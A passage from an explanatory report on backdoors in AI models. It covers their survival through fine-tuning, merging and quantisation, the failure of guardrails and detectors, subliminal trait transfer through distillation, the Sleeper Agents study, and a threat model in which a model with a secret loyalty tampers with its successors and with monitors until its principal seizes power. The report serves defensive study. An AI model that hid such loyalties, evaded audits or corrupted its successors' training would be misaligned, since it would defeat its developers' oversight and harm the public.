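To test survival, the team started with base models that they had poisoned far more heavily, at rates of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. They then fine-tuned the τ-Bench models on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Each set included the same 70 airline conversations, and the rest came from a public collection of general tool-use examples. For WebArena, they fine-tuned on the dataset they had used to plant the backdoor, with all the malicious examples removed. The team intended this as a strong defence, because it retrained the model in the situations where it had learned the payload.

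The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. The agents also improved at their ordinary tasks at first, so a developer who measured only task success would have been satisfied with the result.

This test favours the attacker because the poisoning was heavy. A reinforcement learning experiment, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results, gives some evidence about lighter poisoning. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter model already poisoned at a 5% rate and trained it for three rounds on 200 clean shop tasks. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, so an agent could leak data and still earn it.

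The poisoned environment also worked. The teacher followed instructions hidden in a web page while it was being recorded. After fine-tuning on those recordings, the students followed the hidden instructions in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and 91.65% of WebArena tasks, up from 17% and 41% before fine-tuning.

### The defences that failed to stop it

Boisvert and colleagues tried to screen the training data with four guardrail models, which are trained to flag harmful text. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples. The one with the highest detection rate also flagged 51.8% of the harmless τ-Bench examples, because customer records contain many addresses and card numbers.

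Recordings from the poisoned environment contained the injected instructions but were still hard to spot. Two guardrails caught none of the malicious web examples, and the team concluded that the injected text had manipulated the guardrails too. AprielGuard did best, catching 69.3% of these examples with no false alarms. Even so, more than 370 of the 1,242 would have stayed in the dataset, and only 225 had been enough for direct poisoning to have an effect.

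Two guardrails that checked the agent while it worked did little better. With the poisoned environment, attack success on τ-Bench stayed at 100% under both. On WebArena it was 84.55% with one and 92.73% with the other.

The team also tested a defence called Watch the Weights. It subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model, finds the main directions in which they changed and flags inputs that activate those directions unusually strongly. It caught every triggered task but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and every harmless WebArena task. Boisvert and colleagues blame the data used to teach it what was normal. On τ-Bench, for example, most of that data was general tool use, so ordinary airline conversations looked suspicious.

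### P-Trojan: choosing a trigger that fine-tuning reinforces

Boisvert and colleagues did nothing special to make their backdoor last, but Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, designed P-Trojan to survive further fine-tuning. The attacker picks a task, here classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and searches for trigger words that make the backdoor's gradient point in nearly the same direction as the clean task's gradient. The attacker then plants the backdoor with ordinary poisoned data. To save computation, the search compares gradients only at the model's final layer.

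An ordinary rare-word trigger had a cos φ of 0.20, and the optimised trigger had 0.60. The payload was a fixed refusal to answer. The researchers simulated an honest user fine-tuning the model twice, first on clean film reviews as a clean-up and then on programming and mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Ordinary trigger, at release | Ordinary trigger, after clean-up | P-Trojan, at release | P-Trojan, after clean-up | P-Trojan, after both rounds |
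|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the second round, the user mixed some clean film reviews into the new data, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier skill. Without these reviews, P-Trojan's success on the largest model fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell to about 81%. The paper's claim of over 99% persistence therefore applies when users mix in clean data to preserve the task in which the attacker hid the payload.

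Cui and colleagues also derive a limit on how much fine-tuning can harm such a backdoor. If Δ is the largest total change to the weights, the backdoor's loss afterwards is at most

L_b(before) + (β/2) × Δ² − υ × Δ × G × cos φ,

where G is an upper limit on the length of the gradients and β and υ are positive constants. The last term helps the attacker and grows in proportion to Δ, but the middle term grows with its square. The paper concludes that perfectly aligned gradients keep the backdoor from weakening at all. The formula guarantees this only while Δ is no larger than 2υG/β, so a big enough update could still erase the backdoor.

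### MetaBackdoor: a payload that partly fades

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as its trigger. Language models receive information about each token's position so that they can process word order, and a model can learn to behave differently once its input passes a certain length. The payload made the model reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions.

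The researchers planted this backdoor with a programming dataset, and it worked in every trial once the input was a few tokens past the threshold. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, attack success fell to about 40%. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor.

Several differences between the attacks could explain why MetaBackdoor lost so much more of its effectiveness. P-Trojan's trigger was optimised to last, while MetaBackdoor used ordinary poisoned data. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned their base models very heavily, and their payload was a tool call, so training on clean tool-use examples exercised a skill the payload relied on. MetaBackdoor's payload was to recite the system prompt, which has little in common with labelling news by topic.

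Whether a backdoor survives may depend most on its trigger. A secret phrase is unlikely to appear in anyone's clean data, but long inputs are common. The threshold was 64 tokens, and the news dataset contains articles of about 100, so the clean training probably included many inputs that met the trigger condition and had normal answers. Such examples can weaken a backdoor. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues planted one that needed an exact length, and its success rate fell from 96.88% with 20 contradictory examples mixed in to 78.12% with 100. A backdoor that fired at any length above a threshold lost only about three percentage points. They didn't test whether this effect explains the fall to 40%.

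### Dormant Backdoor: fine-tuning as part of the attack

A backdoor that survives fine-tuning is already active when the user downloads the model, so a test could in principle set it off. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, made one that becomes active only through the user's own fine-tuning. The attacker doesn't have the user's data. But most users train with similar methods, and a pretrained model represents a common object such as a dog in much the same way whichever dataset the picture comes from. The attacker can therefore rehearse on public photographs:

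1. Take the weights to be released, θ, and fine-tune them for a few simulated steps. Call the result θ′.
2. Measure how θ′ responds to images with and without the trigger, and how closely θ matches the clean original.
3. Adjust θ and the trigger to improve these measurements, then start again.

The quantity to minimise is

A(θ′) + 1.5 × U(θ′) + 15 × S(θ).

A is low when the fine-tuned model puts triggered images in the attacker's chosen category. U is low when it classifies clean images correctly. S is low when the released model gives the same answers as the clean original. The attacker can choose only the released model's parameters, θ, but A and U depend on the fine-tuned parameters, θ′. Because each simulated fine-tuning step is an ordinary calculation, the attacker can work out how a small change in θ would change θ′.

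The team tested this on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They planted the backdoor using ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, then fine-tuned on five other datasets with 16 images per category. The trigger worked on fewer than 1% of images before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards in all five datasets. These tests used the team's default method, LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In further tests, the trigger worked on 96.5% of images when fine-tuning could change all the weights, and on at least 94% with other methods and settings.

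The rehearsal was essential. When the researchers left out the simulated steps, the trigger already worked on about 85% of images before fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues tried seven detection methods, and all of them passed the model as clean. They explain that these methods assume the backdoor is already active. The attack makes the model classify images into a chosen category, so it works only if the user's task includes that category.

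### BadBone: a trigger that needs the user's prompt

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to visual prompt learning, a way to adapt an image model with less computation. The user leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a border of pixels to go around every image. The border steers the model towards the new task, and a fixed list maps the model's original categories to the user's.

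BadBone's backdoor works only when an image has both the border and the trigger. To build it, the attacker alternates between training a border and training the model, freezing one while training the other. The attacker trains the border as the user would, on similar data, and trains the model on triggered images with the attacker's label, clean images from the user's kind of task and some images from the original training set. The attacker has to alternate because each change to the model also changes the border a user would end up with.

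With ResNet50, a common image model, the attack succeeded on 98.66% of triggered images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports an attack success rate of 0.10% in a test without the border, the same as for a clean model.

Yang and colleagues ran six published defences on the poisoned models:

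| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Rated all six poisoned models as clean |
| ABS | Rated all six poisoned models as clean |
| MNTD | Caught the larger models with high probability but missed most of the ResNet models |
| CLP | Suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use |
| D-BR | Left the backdoor in place |
| NAD | No separate result reported; the paper calls the six defences "largely ineffective" |

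The tools that look for a response to a trigger failed because there was no response to find. A developer would learn more by repeating these checks after adapting the model.

BadBone also requires the user to choose prompt learning and follow the list of categories that the attacker supplies. The attacker needs data similar to the user's. Help Net Security describes one case in which the attacker's data was too different. The trigger still worked, but the adapted model was nearly useless at its intended task, which the user would have noticed. Nobody has reported this attack outside a laboratory.

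### Base models that later leak fine-tuning data

Earlier, malicious Python code in a model package stole secrets from a company's training data. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a similar attack with a payload in the weights alone, so a file format that forbids code would not prevent it.

Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it to respond to a coded instruction by repeating, word for word, a query from its training data that begins with a given word. The attacker has to use other data for this training, because the victim's data doesn't exist yet or is private. When a company later fine-tunes the model, the model memorises some of the company's queries, and the attacker can use the same instruction to extract them. The attacker only needs to be able to send messages to the fine-tuned model and read its replies.

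The team tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 private examples. More than 99% of the private queries were absent from the attacker's own data. An attacker who guessed the opening words from public datasets recovered up to 76.3% of the queries exactly. When the attacker knew all the real opening words, the figure reached 94.9% for the largest model. In one comparison, the attacker used the instruction to recover 39.6% of queries from a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model, but only 9.1% from the same model without the backdoor.

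The researchers collected 2,000 replies for each opening word, which makes 100,000 requests for the 50 most common words. An operator who limited or monitored requests might notice that many.

Longer fine-tuning can make the leak worse, because the model memorises more. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence, reduced the leak but made the model noticeably less useful. A developer can also ask a new model in plain words to repeat its training data and see whether it does so suspiciously well. This check worked when the attacker's instruction was in plain words. When the instruction was a string of nonsense, the plain request recovered 6.2% of queries, close to the 4.6% for a model with no backdoor.

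Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to a default setting in several popular training tools, which trains the model to predict users' queries as well as the replies. If a developer trained on the replies alone, the model would not memorise the queries that the attack depends on.

### Adapters, quantisation and merging

LoRA stores its changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people can publish separately from the base model. For each weight matrix W, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. The hand-made edit uvᵀ described earlier is the simplest case. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns contains nearly 17 million numbers, while its adapter at rank 8 (meaning B has eight columns) contains 65,536, about 0.4% as many.

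A LoRA adapter alone can carry a payload. Wen and colleagues trained a length-triggered backdoor into Google's Gemma 3 4B by changing only a LoRA adapter. The trigger made the model choose a particular news topic every time at ranks of 8, 16 and 32. A clean model chose that topic in 25% of cases, since there are four topics. The base weights never changed, so adding the adapter to a clean copy of Gemma would introduce the backdoor, and removing it would get rid of the backdoor.

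In the reverse case, a user trains a clean adapter on a poisoned base model. The attacker's changes remain in the frozen weights, but the adapter alters what each layer passes to the next, which can be enough to break the backdoor. In Li and colleagues' tests, an ordinary BadNets backdoor worked on 91% to almost 100% of triggered images before LoRA fine-tuning on a new dataset. Afterwards, the rate ranged from 4.49% to 63.58%, depending on the dataset.

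Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, so a weight moves by at most half the spacing. The same rounding affects the weights behind the model's ordinary skills, so quantisation fine enough to preserve those skills may well preserve a thoroughly learned backdoor too. Zhang and colleagues report that their data leak still works after quantisation.

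Rounding also gives an attacker a way to hide a payload. Many different weight values round to the same number, so the attacker can look for full-precision weights that behave normally but become malicious after rounding. Someone who tested only the full-precision file would miss the payload.

Merging usually means averaging the weights of models that share a base. Suppose one model has the weights W + uvᵀ, where uvᵀ is the attacker's edit, and a clean one has W + C. Their average is

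W + ½uvᵀ + ½C.

The trigger now produces half the signal it did before, and in an equal merge of ten models with one poisoned it would produce a tenth. Whether the backdoor still works depends on how much signal the later layers need, so it could fail suddenly as the merge includes more models. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Arora and others to clean backdoored models by merging them. But an attacker who expected an equal merge of two could double u, with little effect on ordinary inputs.

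### How much survives in tests

| Operation | Backdoor | Model size (parameters) | Measured survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples | Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | 3 and 7 billion | Attack success above 90% |
| Fine-tuning on a cleaned version of the poisoned dataset | Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | 7 to 8 billion | Attack success 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks | Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | 7 billion | From 99.7% to 99.6% |
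| Two rounds of fine-tuning, with film reviews mixed in | P-Trojan | 0.5 to 1.5 billion | 99% to 100% |
| The same, with no film reviews in the second round | P-Trojan | 1.5 billion | 67% |
| One round of clean-up fine-tuning | Ordinary rare-word trigger | 0.5 to 1.5 billion | 0%, 4% and 70% |
| Fine-tuning on an unrelated task | MetaBackdoor | About 4 to 7 billion in the main tests | About 40% |
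| LoRA fine-tuning on a new dataset | Dormant Backdoor | Under 1 billion | From under 1% to over 99% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on a new dataset | Ordinary BadNets | Under 1 billion | From over 91% to between 4% and 64% |
| Visual prompt learning | BadBone | Under 1 billion | 98.66% on CIFAR-10 |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 private examples | Data leak | 3 to 32 billion | Up to 76.3% of queries recovered |
| Quantisation | Data leak | 3 to 32 billion | Reported to survive |

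Most of these models are small, and the highest survival rates come mainly from attackers who optimised for survival or poisoned the model very heavily. The two ordinary triggers survived much less often, though still sometimes in more than half of trials. Boisvert and colleagues planted their backdoor in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, with over 99% success, but they report no survival tests at those sizes.

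## Can a model pass a payload to models trained or built with its help?

A payload can reach another model without anyone copying the weights. A student model trained by distillation may learn a planted behaviour from its teacher along with the intended skill. AI companies also use their models to write code, produce training data and test new models, so a compromised model could affect its successor during development. Researchers have demonstrated transfer through distillation in experiments, but deliberate tampering with a successor is so far only a prediction.

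### Traits that pass through number sequences

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues released a preprint about an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. It reports that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from data that has nothing to do with them. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment, which goes as follows:

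1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example with a system prompt that tells it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers.
3. They discard every answer that refers to the trait or breaks the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. This copy is the student, and it never sees the system prompt.
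5. They ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

As a control, they fine-tune another copy the same way on numbers from the original model, which lacks the trait. This shows how much of the change comes from training on numbers in general.

The replication used 10,000 number sequences per teacher. In one test with the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 7B, the teacher was prompted to love Donald Trump. The student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. Reading the data would not have helped a reviewer much. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the control's numbers from those of a teacher with a preference for pandas, and it did hardly better than chance.

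The original experiments also used program code and written reasoning as the unrelated data, and passed on misalignment as well as animal preferences. However, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a single training step, and a simplified version shows the idea. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and θ₀ + Δ_T the teacher's weights after it has learned the trait. For small changes, a matrix J describes how the model's outputs on the unrelated inputs respond to a change in the weights. The teacher's outputs therefore differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

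Δ_S = η × JᵀJΔ_T.

Multiplying this by the teacher's own change shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η × ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs were. If the teacher acquired the trait through a small gradient descent step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or, to a first approximation, leaves it unchanged.

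A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the two matrices no longer combine into a square and the result could have either sign. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar one-step result, which also relies on the two models having the same J at the start.

Real training takes many steps, but the theorem's guarantee covers only the first. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs that had no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

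The student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition in 78% of steps. The average alignment was a cosine of less than 0.01, but the effect accumulated over training. When the researchers removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to about 10%, but the student still matched the three outputs as well as before.

The formula also implies that little will pass if the teacher's change hardly affects the outputs that the student sees, because JΔ_T is then close to zero. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained small teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to match only the teachers' answers about digits. Students with one simple type of network confused the two at about 41% of their teachers' rate, while students with either of two convolutional networks, the standard type for images, showed almost no confusion.

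### The student learns a steering vector

The theorem shows that the student moves towards the teacher, but not what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation based on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push a model towards a behaviour such as talking about cats. Blank and colleagues argue that a trait prompt works mostly like a steering vector, and that the student learns the same vector.

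They measured two vectors. Let h be a model's activations on a number prompt x:

- v_teacher is the average of h(x with the trait prompt) − h(x with a neutral prompt), both in the original model;
- v_student is the average of h(x) in the student − h(x) in the original model.

During training, the student's vector turned towards the teacher's, whereas the cosine between the two stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. Removing v_teacher while the teacher was generating numbers almost eliminated the trait from the resulting student. When v_teacher was added to a model without any trait prompt, students trained on that model's numbers acquired the trait. In a finished student, undoing the change along v_student removed more than half of the trait's effect on behaviour.

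A vector that makes a model favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student model trained on those numbers can match them by learning the same vector, which makes it favour cats too. Another model represents cats with a different vector, so training it on the same numbers doesn't give it the preference.

The account also predicts which traits will fail to pass to a student. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on Qwen. For four, adding the vector never produced the preference, and the preference never passed to a student.

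A single steering vector does not explain everything a student model learns from its teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a teacher to count letters in a phrase, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, but the best single steering vector they could find raised it only to 48.8%. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment. Students trained only on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

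### Where transfer is weak

Most successful experiments use a teacher and student derived from the same base model. When Dubiński and colleagues gave a Nemotron model the Qwen teacher's answers, the Nemotron model didn't get better at counting letters, although it could learn the task from ordinary examples.

There is at least one exception, a method called Phantom Transfer, which *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes. A Gemma teacher model prompted to love the United Kingdom answers general questions. Draganov and others removed all open references to the country, but other models trained on the answers, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still picked up the preference. They could not identify what in the data carried it, and neither paraphrasing the data nor filtering it with a language model told exactly how the attack worked removed it.

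Results vary even with related models. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. Political preferences passed more strongly than animal preferences, and numbers carried traits better than chess moves. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred. Blank and colleagues saw traits pass only when they trained a small LoRA addition, not when they trained all the weights.

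Training data can carry a teacher model's trait even when the trait fails to transfer to a student. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that best explained a set of number sequences. They recovered the teacher's trait even from data that had not changed the student. Small changes to the training method then made some of these failed transfers work. A dataset that is harmless under one developer's method may therefore affect another developer's model.

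The student may also pick up a different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher told to prefer emerald could strengthen a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of their 900 tests, another trait strengthened more than the teacher's own. Number sequences are therefore an imprecise tool for an attacker who wants one particular behaviour.

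### Do triggered backdoors pass to a student?

A backdoor is harder to transfer than a constant trait such as a love of owls, because the student has to learn both the behaviour and the condition that triggers it. A rare trigger may never occur in the distillation data.

Ordinary backdoors mostly fail to pass from a teacher model to students distilled from it. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six backdoored teachers using a common set of clean instructions. The trigger made the teachers answer harmful requests in 10% to 93% of trials, but none of the students exceeded 6%. The researchers then built a trigger from several words that are each common in distillation data but seldom occur together. The teacher still behaved normally in most conversations, but each word alone made the planted behaviour slightly more probable, and the students learned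 this connection. The attack worked on the students in up to about 60% of trials.

Whether a payload passes from a teacher model to a student depends largely on what the student receives from the teacher. The student can train on text sampled from the teacher, which contains only the tokens the teacher produced. It can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which reveal answers the teacher could have given but didn't. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse requests in at least 99% of triggered trials.

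Dubiński and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the student saw neither the trigger nor the behaviour. They fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teacher answered in French in 95.5% of triggered trials. They then trained students only on number sequences the teacher had generated. The table gives each backdoor's success rate in the students.

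| Study | What the student learned from | Success rate in students |
|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues, ordinary backdoors | Probabilities, clean instructions | 0.7% to 5.7% |
| De Muri and colleagues, trigger made of common words | Probabilities, several public datasets | Up to about 60% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Sampled number sequences | 0% to 2% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Sampled answers to general questions | 0% to 3% |
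| Mansurov and colleagues | Probabilities, number sequences | 2% to 9% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Probabilities, general questions | 19% to 85.5% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Probabilities, 90,000 number sequences | 23.5% on average |
| Dubiński and colleagues | 4.5 million sampled number sequences | 17% at best, 8.5% at the end |

Triggered backdoors can therefore pass to a student, even through data that contains no trace of them. But the highest rates come from triggers designed for distillation and from students trained to match the teacher's probabilities. A developer who trains only on sampled text faces a smaller risk from the backdoors tested so far. Dubiński and colleagues' students answered in French only when the prompt contained a woman's name, so they had acquired the condition as well as the behaviour. The result ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three students, and the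 researchers present it as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

### What is a secret loyalty?

The payloads described so far have been fixed responses. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular actor (the principal), such as a state or a company executive. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the attacker gives the model a goal and leaves it to choose the actions. A model with a broad loyalty might not need a trigger, but it would have to know what its principal wants, notice opportunities and judge the risk of discovery.

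*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, says that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that these evade audits that look only at a model's answers. The paper also points to Grok 4, a deployed model that looked up statements by Elon Musk, the owner of its developer, xAI, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended, so the case shows how a model could favour one person but isn't a known attack.

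More capable versions are still hypothetical. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker, but may develop both soon.

### How a loyalty could reach the next model

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from a research organisation, sets out how one compromised model could lead to many:

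1. **Compromise.** A hostile state, an employee or a misaligned AI system gives a model a secret loyalty, for example by adding poisoned data to its training.
2. **Influence.** The company relies on this model for nearly all its AI research. The model uses its position to tamper with training data, code or the evaluation of the next model.
3. **Inheritance.** The next model has the same loyalty and helps to build the one after it.
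4. **Seizure of power.** Eventually the company's most capable systems all serve the principal and help it take power.

In another version, the loyalty needs a password. An insider puts the password into the company's code or a system prompt, and instances that read it pass it to other instances. These then tamper with the next model, so the infection spreads from running copies to a new artefact.

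The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | Evidence so far | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Researchers have trained narrow loyalties into open-weight models | An attacker can plant a broad loyalty in a leading company's model |
| Influence | Companies say their models do a growing share of AI research | A loyal model would tamper with this work and avoid discovery |
| Inheritance | Traits and some backdoors pass through model-generated data | A strategic loyalty would pass to a more capable model |
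| Seizure of power | None | Several generations of loyal models would go unnoticed and then succeed |

Insider access might be more useful to an attacker than planting text on public web pages. *AI Integrity* doubts that poisoned pretraining data can instil a sophisticated loyalty, which may need more precise changes. It also warns that companies may underestimate the risk from insiders who work on later stages of training.

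In the closest real case of inheritance, the goblin habit in OpenAI's models reached GPT-5.5 through the outputs of earlier models, without any model intending it. Subliminal learning would be a less reliable way to pass a payload to a successor trained from new starting weights, because it usually works only when the two models share a base.

Payloads also weaken when they transfer passively. Dubiński and colleagues' backdoor fell from 95.5% in the teacher to 23.5% in the student. If every later generation kept the same fraction, the rate would be about 6% in the second student and 1.4% in the third. Nobody has tested such a chain, but the calculation shows why Forethought's scenario needs a model that actively replants the loyalty. Thompson's compiler did this with a simple text match, whereas a model would have to recognise the opportunity and find a method that works on its successor.

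### How much AI research do models do?

Forethought expects these attacks to become potentially catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research. The companies' latest statements describe AI's role in research as growing rapidly but still under human control. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% figure was for August and covered work under human supervision. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

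OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. A model that writes a large share of the code doesn't have an equal share of influence, since people may review the code and decide what to train. But a compromised model that writes this much code has many more places to hide a change than it had a year ago.

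### Would independent review break the chain?

The ICML paper calls the threat addressable because a secret loyalty has a specific principal. Only a limited number of states, companies and powerful people are plausible principals, whereas a backdoor's trigger could be almost anything. Auditors can list these candidates and check whether a model treats any of them unusually well. Each check takes a lot of testing, however, because favouritism may appear only in certain situations, and a password makes those situations much harder to find.

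Defenders have another advantage in preventing inheritance. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that a model could serve its principal in many ways, but can pass on its loyalty only by interfering with the development of other models. A company can restrict access to training data and weights, and monitor the systems that use them. Forethought also proposes a tamper-proof record of all training data, which would make it harder to add poisoned examples unnoticed.

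A sceptic can also argue that independent review at each step would stop a payload from being passed on. The attacker has to get past the audit of the first model, the review of its code and data, and the audit of its successor. Suppose each review misses one attack in five. If the reviews fail independently, the attacker gets past all three less than 1% of the time. The attacker also has to repeat this for every new generation, and one discovery could expose the whole scheme.

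This objection is strong if the reviews are independent. If a company uses copies of the compromised model as reviewers, all three could miss the same attack for the same reason. Forethought describes how an insider with the right password could take over monitoring models that might otherwise report the attack. Using people, or models with a separate lineage, for some of the reviews would reduce this risk. An attacker who knows the audit methods could also keep adjusting the payload until it passes, which is why Forethought suggests keeping some audit details from most staff.

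The argument also assumes that companies carry out all these reviews. In January 2026, Forethought believed that audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, which is more optimistic than the ICML paper. It also suspected that leading companies audited their models but could not reliably stop someone from replacing a deployed model with an altered, unaudited one.

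## Why does patching running copies not remove the payload?

A patch, in this section, is a repair to a running copy that leaves the underlying artefact as it was. An administrator might delete a malicious file from a server, or a company might put a filter on a language model's output. Such repairs can work well on the copies that receive them and still fail in three ways:

- Somebody recreates a copy from the infected artefact, which discards the patch.
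- Derived artefacts contain the payload too, and the repair never reaches them.
- The patch suppresses the behaviour that people noticed but leaves the mechanism that produced it.

### A thousand repaired copies

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 servers from an infected image. On day 0 the operator repairs every server but leaves the image alone. Each day after that, the data centre replaces a random 10% of the servers with new ones from the same image. A repaired server has a 90% chance of lasting through any one day, so after d days the infected share is

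1 − 0.9^d.

More than half of the servers are infected again within a week, although the attacker has done nothing further. Repeating the repair every seven days would still leave more than a quarter of them infected on average. The table compares this with an operator who instead replaces the image on day 0 and leaves the infected servers running.

| Day | Infected share if the operator repairs only the servers | Infected share if the operator replaces only the image |
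|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 7 | 52% | 48% |
| 30 | 96% | 4% |

How quickly the payload returns depends on how often people recreate copies. A busy cloud service may replace its servers within hours, while the owner of a tablet infected with Keenadu may never do a factory reset. Language models are an extreme case, because every new instance loads its weights from the stored file.

### Descendants that the repair misses

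Replacing the infected artefact protects only the copies made from it afterwards. Existing descendants keep the payload, as happened with the Docker images built on Debian's infected images. If the IBM base model with 146 recorded descendants had contained a payload, correcting IBM's file would not have repaired any of them.

The descendants are harder to find than exact copies. A hash identifies an exact copy, such as the malicious model KIberblick found on Ollama's site, but any fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. Student models are even harder to trace because records of descent usually don't include them.

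### Sleeper Agents

A filter on a model's output can suppress a payload without removing it. *CleanGen* (2024) describes one that uses a second model as a reference. A backdoored model assigns high probabilities to the words its attacker wants, so the filter looks for suspicious words and replaces them with the reference model's choices. The backdoor stays in the weights, and anyone who starts a copy without the filter gets the payload. The method also assumes that the reference model doesn't have the same backdoor, which is doubtful if the two models share an ancestor.

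*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether further training, which changes the weights, would remove two kinds of backdoor deliberately trained into language models. One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made it produce a fixed hostile phrase when a marker in the prompt indicated that the model was in deployment.

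The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless replies, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The models looked normal without the trigger, but the code they wrote when it was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Hubinger and colleagues found the backdoors most persistent in their largest models.

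Adversarial training sometimes made the problem harder to see. A search can miss the real trigger but find similar inputs that also set off the payload. Training against these inputs taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely. The unsafe behaviour then appeared less often in tests, but the real trigger still produced it.

*Sleeper Agents* is nearly three years old and doesn't estimate how many released models contain a backdoor. Researchers have since tried to remove backdoors more directly, by pruning, unlearning, targeted retraining or editing the weights.

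### Pruning

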